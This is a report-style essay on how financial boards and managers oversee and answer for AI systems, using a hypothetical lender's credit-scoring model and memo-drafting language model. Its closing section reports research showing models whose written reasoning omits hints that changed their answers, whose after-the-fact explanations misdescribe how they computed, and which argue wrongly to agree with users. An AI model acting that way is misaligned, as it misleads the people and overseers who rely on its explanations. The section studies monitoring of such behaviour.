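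A risk appetite is only useful if somebody can check whether the firm is keeping to it. Rather than declare "a low appetite for AI risk", which would rule out nothing, the lender's board could say that officers should disagree with no more than 10% of automatic refusals, either overall or in any group large enough to measure.

Most uses of AI do not need to reach the board. Legara (2026), in *A board's expectations on AI strategy and governance*, reserves "board-level visibility" for material systems, such as those for credit approval or pricing. But a document summariser bundled with office software becomes material once loan officers use it on bank statements.

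### What is lost on the way up

Suppose that on 1 July the lender switches to a new source of payroll data, and System A starts to miss some wages of people paid weekly. These people account for 5% of automatic refusals, or about 110 of the 2,200 each month. An officer who looked at their files would reverse 40% of those refusals, or 44 a month, compared with 4% for everyone else.

The system's owner, the head of consumer lending, reports one average to the risk committee:

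(0.05 × 40%) + (0.95 × 4%) = 5.8%

This is well below the 10% limit. The monthly check of 50 random refusals does not help much, because it would include only two or three people paid weekly. Officers must disagree with more than five of the 50 to trigger a review, which would happen in only about one month in fifteen. The remedy is to report the worst group next to the average and to take extra samples from small groups.

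The committee then selects what to pass on. It oversees many uses of AI but might send the board only five items, so a figure within its limit is an obvious one to leave out. Owners also have some control over what looks like a problem. ASIC found a firm that responded to unexpected outputs by changing its model's thresholds until the results were back within its risk appetite, without looking for the cause or checking the effect on customers. Its board would have seen the problem disappear and had no reason to ask about it.

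Talking to executives may not give directors an independent view of the firm's AI systems. *Governance of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports a survey from that year in which boards had strong contact about AI with chief executives and technology executives. These executives are often the people promoting the systems, so the board should decide in advance what its AI report must contain and have the risk function fill it in. The head of validation should also be able to speak to directors without the executives present.

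Delay does further damage. July's figures reach the owner on 8 August and the committee on 20 August, but the board does not meet until 14 October. By then the fault has lasted 15 weeks and produced about 150 refusals that an officer would have reversed. Corporate Board Member's *New Research* reports that fewer than half of directors regularly receive real-time or near-real-time performance data between meetings. More data would not necessarily help, because a part-time director with a live dashboard would probably stop looking at it. Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026) recommends combining strategic reviews and periodic monitoring with escalation when something happens, which requires much less attention from directors.

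Directors may now also lose information when AI summarises their papers. A summary could leave out the one line about weekly pay and still read smoothly. In the bank survey, 22% used AI to compile the board book, the set of papers for a meeting. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, reports that 82% of 104 directors of US public companies had used AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. Summarising board books was among the most common uses, and 54% said their company had no policy on directors' use of AI.

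### A one-page board report

Now suppose that the lender's complaints team must alert the risk function whenever ten people from one group complain within a month. It does so on 14 August. From 17 August the owner sends applicants who are paid weekly to loan officers, who also re-examine the 170 refusals since 1 July and reverse 68 of them. The board's report for July to September could then look like this:

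| | System A: automatic refusals | System B: draft credit memos |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality and volume | High; 6,440 refusals | High; about 43,600 memos |
| Changes since last meeting | New payroll data; people paid weekly now go to officers | Supplier installed a new version on 2 September |
| Errors against limit | Officers disagreed with 7 of 150 sampled refusals (5%); limit 10% | 5 of 200 sampled drafts left out an important fact (2.5%); limit 2% |
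| Worst group | Paid weekly: 68 of 170 (40%); limit 10% | Joint applicants: 3 of the 5 errors |
| Complaints | 9.5 per 1,000 refusals, up from 6.0; limit 10 | None traced to a memo, but customers never see the memos |
| Overrides | Officers reversed 31 of 180 refusals when applicants asked, besides the 68 | Officers corrected 1% of drafts |
| Incidents | One: missing wages, now fixed | None reported |
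| Supplier dependence | Built in-house; one payroll data supplier | One supplier, which also supports 12 other uses; fallback untested |

Above the table, one line would give the whole inventory: 60 uses, of which 4 are high, 11 medium and 45 low, with the other two high-rated uses inside their limits. Below it would come the decision that management needs from the board, which is whether System B may carry on above its error limit while validators retest it. The page would end with the triggers for escalation between meetings. The chair of the board's risk committee must hear within one working day if:

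- a high-rated system breaches a limit that the board set
- one fault harms more than 50 customers
- someone suspends a high-rated system, or tries to and cannot
- a supplier's failure stops a high-rated system for more than a day
- any AI system acts outside its approved purpose.

The payroll fault met two of these conditions, so the chair would have known about it in August.

The report also gives directors reason to ask how well officers check the drafts. If 2.5% of drafts omit an important fact, almost 1,100 memos a quarter are affected. Officers corrected only 1% of drafts, so they may be missing more than half of the errors. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%. A director might reasonably ask for a larger sample before deciding anything drastic.

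Compare a report on the same three months that conveys very little:

> The AI programme's status is green, with 60 use cases live and 4,000 staff hours saved. System A's accuracy is 95%. There have been no critical incidents. The supplier's presentation on its next model is attached.

All of this could be true. The 95% comes from the same sample of 150 refusals, but leaves out the group that fared worst. The 68 people wrongly refused do not count as a critical incident if the owner defines "critical" by the lender's losses. System B is missing because nobody has a single accuracy figure for it. The hours saved matter to strategy, but the FSB's draft lists time savings and staff uptake only as possible additions to a board's reports on risks, performance, failures and audits.

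### What Australian supervisors found

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and the trustees of pension funds, has given one of the more direct accounts of how boards handle AI. In late 2025 it examined selected large firms from all three industries, and on 30 April 2026 it set out the results in a letter to every firm it regulates.

All the firms in APRA (2026) were adopting AI, and many were already trying or introducing it in work such as loan processing, claims triage and fraud prevention. Their boards were strongly interested in the benefits, particularly productivity and customer experience, but many were still developing the technical literacy needed to challenge management effectively on AI risks. APRA also noted "an overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries" and found that boards had not sufficiently examined risks such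 as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations.

Even an honest vendor's presentation is a poor substitute for a board report. The supplier of System B can explain what its model does in general, but it doesn't know that the lender's memos on joint applications repeatedly contain errors.

APRA expects boards, at a minimum, to do two things:

- Maintain enough understanding of AI to set strategic direction and to provide effective challenge and oversight.
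- Oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, with effective monitoring and reporting, including on third parties, and clearly defined triggers for timely action when AI does not operate as expected.

An attachment for executives helps to explain why boards lean on vendors, because the firms it describes gave their boards few independent people to consult. Many internal audit and risk functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents and automated decisions, so their checks often came after the system was in use. Firms relied on occasional, sample-based checks, and few monitored their models continuously for drift or bias. Some treated AI as "just another technology", and some depended heavily on one supplier. Staff used AI tools outside the approved controls, and many firms tried to prevent this mainly with written policies or after-the-fact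 checks.

APRA told executives to keep an inventory, assign owners for a system's whole life, involve people in high-risk decisions, and have fallbacks where AI supports critical operations. It wants continuous monitoring in proportion to how critical the use is, and risk and audit staff who can assess AI systems for themselves. It warned of stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

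APRA does not say how many firms it examined or how many boards fell short, so "many" could mean a third of them or nearly all. Its evidence is still valuable because a supervisor can ask for documents and question executives, whereas a survey records only what directors choose to say. The firms were also among the largest in the country. Smaller firms probably have less expertise on their boards, although they may have fewer AI systems to oversee.

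#### Decisions to make before a crisis

In June and July 2026, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables on the most advanced AI models, with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026), published on 27 August, deals mainly with cyber attacks and outages, but its advice on escalation applies equally to a faulty lending system.

Participants said that poor escalation and delegation could be as disruptive as weak technical controls. In a fast incident there may be no time to consult the board and settle disagreements, so they wanted boards to decide beforehand on matters such as who has authority to escalate, what to restore first and how to communicate. The paper suggests asking whether the firm has already made its main decisions on escalation, shutdown, recovery and communications, and tested them under pressure. If people would first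 debate those decisions during an incident, the firm should treat that as a priority gap.

At the lender, the owner can suspend System A, but the board has to decide whether lending should slow down or stop if there are too few officers to read the extra files. Rehearsing a suspension for one afternoon would show whether the officers can cope.

The paper records what participants said, not the results of any test of their firms. Many said boards took notice after the AI company Anthropic published a blog post about the risks of its Mythos model. Nobody could expect a bank's own reports to predict another company's product, but this suggests that outside news can get a board's attention faster than its regular papers do. ASIC has tried to reach directors directly. According to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, it told firms to table and discuss its May 2026 letter on AI at their boards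 and risk committees.

### What surveys show about directors

In a survey cited in Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026), 66% of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, and nearly one in three said AI was not on the agenda. Axios also reports that only 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI-related expertise. In McCormick's survey of banks the figure was 21%, though respondents may call a colleague an expert on fairly little evidence.

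Boards discuss AI more than they used to. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) from NACD, the US association of company directors, more than 62% of respondents set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, a significant increase. Protiviti and BoardProspects' *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) found that far fewer, 26%, discuss it every time they meet. TechIntelPro gives that survey's sample as 772 directors and executives worldwide. Companies that discussed AI regularly also reported higher returns from it, but the discussion may not be the cause, since a company whose AI is doing well has more to discuss.

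These surveys count discussions, and a board could discuss AI at every meeting without seeing an error rate. There is less evidence on the reports that boards receive. In ASIC's review, the better firms sent their boards regular reports on AI risk as a whole, while weaker ones sent occasional reports on some of the risks, or none. ASIC does not say how many firms were in each group.

### Is AI different from other technical subjects?

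UK law requires directors to have a working understanding of their company's material uses of AI, but not technical expertise, according to Mondaq's *AI And Directors' Duties*. C S Setty, the chairman of the State Bank of India, takes a similar view in Business Standard's *AI errors could pose cascading risks to financial institutions*. He says directors need to understand the risks of AI rather than how to implement it. Bank directors also oversee tax, derivatives and computer security, and few of them could do that work themselves, so it may seem unfair to demand more of them for AI.

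Directors need not be engineers, as the objection says, but in older subjects they rely on experts. An outside auditor checks the accounts, and an actuary bound by professional standards signs off an insurer's reserves. APRA's findings suggest that the equivalent people for AI often lack the skills. A board can oversee System A much as it would any other credit risk, but few people have validated anything like System B, so directors have less expert judgement to rely on.

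Directors also need to know enough to recognise a bad answer. Anyone can ask which customers a system misjudges, but if the head of consumer lending replies that the system is 95% accurate, a director has to notice that this does not answer the question.

### Which remedies help?

Training is the most common suggestion, and its value depends on the content. The FSB's draft describes large financial groups whose directors took master classes, developed with universities and consultants, to build a "transformative mindset". That may help a board to back an ambitious AI strategy, but it may not prepare the board to question one. Setty suggests adding AI to the annual cyber security drill expected of Indian bank boards. The lender could do something similar cheaply by giving directors the uninformative report for July to September, asking what else they would want to know, and then showing them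 the full report.

An expert director can help the whole board notice evasive answers. Financial firms want more of these experts. PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which included 118 directors of financial companies, found a sharp rise in demand for new directors with AI expertise. Boards should have room for them, since 57% of respondents in the bank survey expected one or two of their directors to retire through 2027. But the other directors might stop asking questions and leave AI to the expert, whose knowledge may also become outdated quickly. Investors who spoke to the accounting firm EY did not expect an AI expert on every board, and most cared more about how the full board was building its knowledge.

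Outside advisers can bring current knowledge without taking up a board seat. But a consultancy that hopes to install the firm's next AI system has much the same conflict of interest as a vendor. The board should choose and pay the adviser itself, and assign a narrow task, such as checking 500 of System B's memos against the original documents.

A dedicated board committee would have more time for AI, but it would add another layer of people selecting and summarising information. MAS does not require an AI committee where existing structures are adequate. Seven of the firms ASIC reviewed had, or were setting up, a committee or council to oversee AI, and the poorer examples met infrequently and had vague mandates. The lender has only four high-rated uses, so it can give the job to its existing board risk committee.

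The lender should improve its report first, because even a well-trained director won't find out about the people paid weekly from a bad report. It should then get a risk or audit specialist who can test System B independently. That person would be there every day, while even an expert director would see the system's results only four times a year.

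## Who answers when an AI-driven decision goes wrong?

System A, the lender's credit score, wrongly refused 68 people who are paid weekly because a new payroll data source left out some of their wages. The lender has to put that right, whoever caused it. Whether the head of consumer lending or the directors must also answer personally depends on different tests.

| Who answers | What the other side must prove | Usual consequence |
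|---|---|---|
| The firm | It broke a rule or a contract, often with no need to show that anyone was careless | Redress, fines, orders to change |
| UK senior manager | The firm broke a rule in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it | Fine, ban |
| Australian accountable person | The person did not take reasonable steps, or lacked honesty or care | Disqualification, loss of deferred bonus |
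| Australian director or officer | The person took less care than a reasonable person would in the same job | Fine, disqualification |
| Delaware director | The director acted in bad faith | Damages, paid to the company |

### The firm: Earnest's settlement

Earnest, a US company that makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the state's allegations. Earnest denied them, and no court ruled on them.

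Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model considered the loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The model was a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, so anyone who read it could have seen that it used this rate. But Earnest allegedly never tested its models for unequal effects. Until June 2023, it also automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay.

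Earnest had written policies, but its staff allegedly did not follow them. The compliance officer was supposed to receive a written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy, but never received one. Only a senior credit officer or the credit committee was allowed to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 ordinary underwriters overrode the model on both approval and price, and had no set way to record why. Earnest then allegedly built its model for new student loans partly or wholly to replicate those decisions.

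The refusal letters were wrong because employees picked the reasons from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors the models used. When the true reason was missing, they chose another. Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into the lending model.

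Earnest agreed to:

- set up an algorithmic oversight team, with a chairperson responsible for fair lending tests, the inventory and documentation
- test its lending models every year, and consider extra tests after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee
- record each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results
- let anyone at the company report concerns about bias without repercussions
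- adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending, and that it can check every reason in every refusal letter
- stop using the college default rate and school rank
- report to the Attorney General, with annual reports for three years after the first.

Much of this resembles the approval process the lender applied to System A, and it would have cost Earnest far less to set up before launch. The settlement also released Earnest's officers and employees from the Attorney General's civil claims over the same conduct, so no individual had to answer to her for it. The new terms set out a clear job for the chairperson but not for the board.

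### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish bank executives, who could say that a committee had made the decisions in question. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, now part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to most other financial firms since December 2019.

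Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the firm's business that person manages. Banks and the larger firms also keep a map of how the statements fit together. The regime has no separate role for AI. Technology usually belongs to the chief operations officer, model risk to the chief risk officer and loans to the head of lending, so after a failure each could say another was responsible. If the lender were a large UK bank, its head of consumer lending might well be a senior manager. That person's statement could then cover "every system that decides or shapes a personal loan application, including its data", and the chief risk officer's could cover independent validation.

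When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against a senior manager if it shows that:

- the firm broke the rule
- the person was a senior manager at the time
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which it happened
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing.

The burden of proof is on the regulator. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this in 2016 before it took effect. The FCA says it will consider what a competent manager would have done at the time, without hindsight. Senior managers must also follow personal conduct rules, one of which requires them to delegate only to suitable people and oversee them.

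For the payroll fault, the regulator would first need to find that the lender had broken a rule. It would then look at the 1 July data change. System A's approval requires a review of any proposed change to the data. The regulator would have a weak case if the head of consumer lending requested that review, validators tested the new data, and the head acted within three days of the August alert. It would have a strong case if the head switched the data without telling anyone. The head's ability to explain System A's mathematics would not matter in either case.

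Neither UK regulator appears to have punished a senior manager over an AI system yet. The closest precedent is the PRA's fine of £81,620 in April 2023 against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. He had relied on the supplier's written confirmation without challenging it enough, though the PRA did not expect him to understand every line of the platform's code. Managers who rely on a vendor's assurances about its AI could face similar criticism.

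#### Does "reasonable steps" tell managers enough?

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the guidance was to cover the "level of assurance" expected of senior managers for harm caused through AI. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes the same request as guidance on how much managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

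In its April reply, the FCA said it had engaged extensively with the industry over the previous 12 months. It also cited its 2024 AI Update, which explains how the Senior Managers Regime and the FCA's rules on customer outcomes apply to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October, within the committee's deadline.

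The committee had a point, because a manager who reads "reasonable steps" cannot tell whether to commission 200 test cases or 20,000. But requiring every manager to have the same level of understanding would be a mistake, because a manager responsible for an email sorter needs to understand less than one responsible for automatic refusals. Managers would learn more from two or three worked cases in which the FCA said whether it would have taken action against the person in charge, and why.

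Reforms to the regime will not settle this. In July 2025, the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA consulted on changes that would begin in 2026 and are mainly meant to reduce paperwork. They did not propose a senior management role for AI or a different test for reasonable steps. One proposal that does matter for AI would let firms send the regulators updated statements of responsibilities every six months, instead of after each significant change. A lender can move a language model from drafting memos to contacting customers in less than six months, so it should update its own copy on the day that responsibility for a system moves.

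### Australia's Financial Accountability Regime

Australia has a similar system, the Financial Accountability Regime, which APRA and ASIC run together. It has covered banks since March 2024, and insurers and pension fund trustees since March 2025. Directors and senior executives are "accountable persons", and larger firms must give the regulators a statement of each person's responsibilities and a map of reporting lines.

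Accountable persons must act with honesty, care and diligence, and take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to the firm's financial soundness and material breaches of certain laws, including consumer credit law. The statute describes reasonable steps in more detail than the British one does. They include appropriate governance and risk controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. When two people hold the same responsibility, both owe the duty, and neither can avoid it by blaming the other.

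The penalties for individuals are weaker in that a breach of these personal duties does not by itself lead to a fine. The regulators can disqualify an accountable person, and the firm must cut the person's deferred bonus for a breach. ASIC can still seek a fine under the general law on directors and officers, as it did against the leaders of a casino company.

### Directors' duties: *ASIC v Bekier*

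Star Entertainment ran casinos in Sydney and Queensland. Its largest "junket", a business that brings in wealthy gamblers, was Suncity, which had a private gaming room at the Sydney casino. Managers learned of alarming conduct by Suncity's representatives there. Star also let customers fund gambling with China UnionPay bank cards, which UnionPay prohibited, and misled its own bank about it. In December 2022 ASIC sued eleven directors and executives for failing to act with the care and diligence that section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act requires.

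Two executives admitted breaches before trial. On 5 March 2026 the Federal Court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had also breached their duties. It dismissed the case against seven former non-executive directors. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Bekier mishandled a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering and failed to escalate the card problem properly to the board, while Martin failed to inform the board properly about Suncity and took part in misleading the bank.

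In June the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years. It ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven years. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) reports that both filed appeals on 14 July.

In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, the judge, Michael Lee (2026), explained that ASIC's claims against the directors he cleared had failed on the case it had pleaded. He had found little evidence that those directors were vigilant. He added that governance seldom fails because information is entirely absent, and that more often somebody sees the danger and does not raise the alarm, or nobody asks the obvious question.

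#### What the court said about board papers and AI

In the lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chief Justice of New South Wales (Bell, 2026) quotes the main principles from Lee's judgment on liability. Directors may rely on management's information without checking it, unless they know, or with ordinary care should have known, facts that make reliance unsafe. If something would make a prudent director suspicious, the director has to ask about it.

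For example, suppose the lender's board had known only that System A was 95% accurate. The directors could probably have relied on that figure. If their report had also shown that complaints had jumped from 6.0 to 9.5 per 1,000 refusals, a director who asked no questions would be in a weaker position. A better report therefore gives directors more to answer for, but that is a poor reason to leave the complaint figures out.

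Lee also commented on the size of board papers, comparing the modern pack to "an electronic publishing project", according to *AI and board reporting*, an article by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). He suggested that management includes so much partly to protect itself from criticism. But according to the official summary of the judgment, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026), directors cannot excuse themselves by saying they could not cope with the volume, so boards have to control what they receive.

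This led Lee to discuss AI, which he accepted many directors already use informally to prepare for meetings. He thought boards should adopt formal policies on this use instead of quietly tolerating it, and that technology may help directors understand their papers but cannot replace their judgment. No AI system had caused the trouble at Star, so these remarks did not decide the case. They also concern only directors' use of AI for reading, not what a board must know about the AI its company uses on customers.

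#### What lawyers have added

The law firm Holding Redlich goes further than the court did. It combines the case with an ASIC letter on cyber security and concludes that directors should treat AI as a source of risk to the whole enterprise. This advice is sensible but rests mainly on the letter. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the ruling, describing AI as a way to manage information overload but not as a replacement for a director's own judgment.

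In his lecture, Bell suggested that one might argue directors now need a close knowledge of their company's AI to meet the basic duty of care. He was speaking outside court, so his remarks are not binding, but they indicate how a future case could go.

Bell also reviewed the statutory defences. Australian directors may delegate their powers to a "person", which an AI system is not. They may usually rely on an employee's or expert's advice, but only after assessing it independently, which is difficult if nobody can trace how an AI system produced it. A director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation would probably also lose the protection the law gives honest business judgments, because directors must have their own reasons. Bell suggested that boards could require management to disclose when it has used AI to prepare a paper and how it checked the result. The lender could adopt that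 rule at its next meeting at almost no cost.

### The oversight duty in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight. The Court of Chancery set it out in *Caremark* in 1996. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings, but not if they are merely careless.

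Shareholders rarely won lawsuits accusing directors of failing to oversee a company, but in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed one to proceed in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee, regular discussion or reporting process for food safety, although ice cream was the company's main business. The board's written records still mattered in the dispute in February 2026, when Bloomberg Law published *Blue Bell Board's Scant Listeria Notes Raise Questions*.

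The standard for holding directors liable remains hard to meet. On 13 August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors over the door plug that blew out of an airliner in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) quotes the court as saying that directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized".

No Delaware court appears to have held directors liable for failing to oversee an AI system. Two recent disputes come close without settling the matter:

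- In April 2026 a pension fund sued Adobe's officers and directors in a federal court, alleging that they had the company train a model on pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Investor Sues Board Over AI Training Copyright Accusations* (2026). The fund accuses them of choosing an unlawful strategy, which differs from failing to monitor a system.
- In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, which Bell discusses, a chief executive wanted to escape a possible payment of $250 million to the sellers of a games studio. The company's lawyers warned him about the risks, so he turned to ChatGPT and followed most of its recommendations. The Court of Chancery found that the company had breached its contract. It did not rule on his duties as an officer.

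Still, *Marchand* would apply naturally to a lender that automatically refuses tens of thousands of people, because fair and lawful lending is as central to its business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. A board that received the one-page report on System A would be fairly safe from liability, but one that did not oversee AI at all would be much more exposed.

### Can anyone take reasonable steps over a system that nobody can explain?

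Martin knew what was happening at Star and could have told the board, but the manager responsible for System B, the language model that drafts credit memos, may not know of a problem to report. If the model omits a second mortgage from one memo in a thousand, and nobody can say why or when, it may seem unfair to blame the manager.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. But a machine that learns can change its own rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict its behaviour, and nobody has enough control over it to deserve the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept harm for which no person is responsible.

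The argument fits System B better than System A. Neither normally rewrites itself while it operates, but System B's output is much harder to predict.

The usual reply is that the manager still controlled whether to use the system. Whoever chose to use System B for lending knew that its errors would be hard to predict, and can be asked to explain that choice. A US federal court took a similar view in May 2026, in a case about government officials who had used ChatGPT to sort grants. The law firm Sidley reports that the court would not let the government escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT", which was its "chosen instrument". That ruling concerned an institution's liability, not a manager's personal liability.

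If "nobody could have explained it" were a good defence, managers could reduce their risk by choosing the most opaque system on the market. The law should instead encourage them to choose systems they can explain. The less a manager can explain a system, the more evidence they should need from other sources, or the narrower the use they should permit.

However, answering for the choice does not make the manager guilty of everything that follows. Suppose the head of consumer lending had System B tested on thousands of old files, restricted it to drafts and reported to the board when its error rate passed the limit. If the system then made a mistake of a kind nobody had seen before, the head could give a full account and still deserve no punishment. There may be nobody who deserves blame in such a case, but the lender would still compensate the customer.

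#### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned about the opposite mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the people inside the car, whereas the human operator, she argued, takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The pilots of that flight made serious errors, but only after the autopilot had suddenly left them in a confusing situation they had little practice handling.

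At the lender, the obvious candidate for blame is the loan officer who signs a refusal after spending five minutes on System B's memo, especially since reviewers often miss a machine's errors. A senior manager can also be blamed. If the chief executive buys a system and then adds it to a junior executive's statement of responsibilities, the regulator will have a named person to hold responsible, but perhaps not the one who made the decision.

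The lender can guard against this by asking whether each person named in its inventory could have narrowed, delayed or stopped the system's use. If the head of consumer lending has no budget for testing and cannot suspend System B without the chief executive's consent, the chief executive should answer for it.

A manager can take reasonable steps over a system that nobody can explain, because most of those steps concern where the firm uses the system, how the firm tests it and how the firm responds to warnings. The exception is a decision that the law requires the firm to explain, such as a loan refusal in the United States. If nobody can find out why a system refused an applicant, the manager's only reasonable step is to prevent the firm from using it to refuse people.

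## Can a generative model's output be explained?

Suppose a loan officer turns down an applicant after reading a memo from System B, the lender's language model, and the applicant asks why. The officer can point to the memo, but somebody then has to find out why the model produced that memo.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. An applicant's file might contain 15,000 of them. System B turns these into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. The result is a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

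P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the memo so far reads "The applicant's income is" and only three words have a serious chance of coming next:

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | 4.0 | 65% | 83% |
| regular | 3.2 | 29% | 17% |
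| irregular | 1.5 | 5% | 0.6% |

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A 500-word memo takes about 700 such steps. Each choice affects the later ones. If the software draws "irregular", which happens about one time in twenty at T = 1, the next sentence may well discuss seasonal work.

### Why Shapley values do not carry over

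Shapley values divided System A's credit score among three features. System B has no single number to divide and no short list of features. An analyst could treat each document in the file as a feature, but even 12 documents would require 4,096 runs of the model.

Choosing a replacement for a missing document is also hard. If the analyst uses another applicant's payslip, the names in the file no longer match, and that mismatch may change the memo.

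The output is the biggest difficulty. An analyst can pick one sentence of the memo and calculate how probable it was. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes similar work on a small scale, in which Gao used Shapley values to measure how much individual tokens in a model's reasoning mattered. But if the memo left out a second mortgage, there is no sentence about it to score, and the omission may be what the approver most needs to know.

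### Reasons the model gives afterwards

The easiest way for the lender to get an explanation is to ask System B why it described the income as stable. System B will answer immediately, but it generates that answer as new text, in the same way it generated the memo, so the answer may not describe the earlier calculation at all.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the activity inside its model Claude as it did simple sums, and compared this with Claude's own account of its method. According to Inc. Russia, they found that Claude ran two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the exact result. But when asked how it had added two numbers, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the one. The same research found that Claude could produce plausible but logically wrong arguments in order to agree with a user.

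An approver can therefore treat the reasons a model gives afterwards as suggestions to check. If System B cites three regular salary payments, an officer can look for them in the bank statements. Finding them would show that the reason is true, but not that it influenced the memo.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because it can affect the answer.

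Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested how much such reasoning leaves out. Two models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. A loan file contains many such hints. If a broker has written "longstanding client, should be fine", System B could base its memo on that remark while its reasoning discusses only income.

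Those questions contained planted hints, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. For example, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Disclosure may also depend on whether a hint is harmful or helpful. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reviewer who saw that it acknowledged the harmful hints could easily conclude that the reasoning was complete.

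#### Newer models

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 more recent models by removing one sentence of their reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. Some models trained specifically to reason depended on their steps much more. The tasks were judging whether a text was positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems. The models may not need written steps for such easy tasks, so the result may not hold for a complicated loan file. The test costs one or two dollars per model and task, so the lender could repeat it on its own memos.

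*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* attributes a more basic objection to Parcalabescu and Frank. All these tests compare outputs with other outputs, so they may measure how consistent a model is rather than how it works inside. This mostly limits what a good result can show. If a hint changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is still incomplete, however the model works inside.

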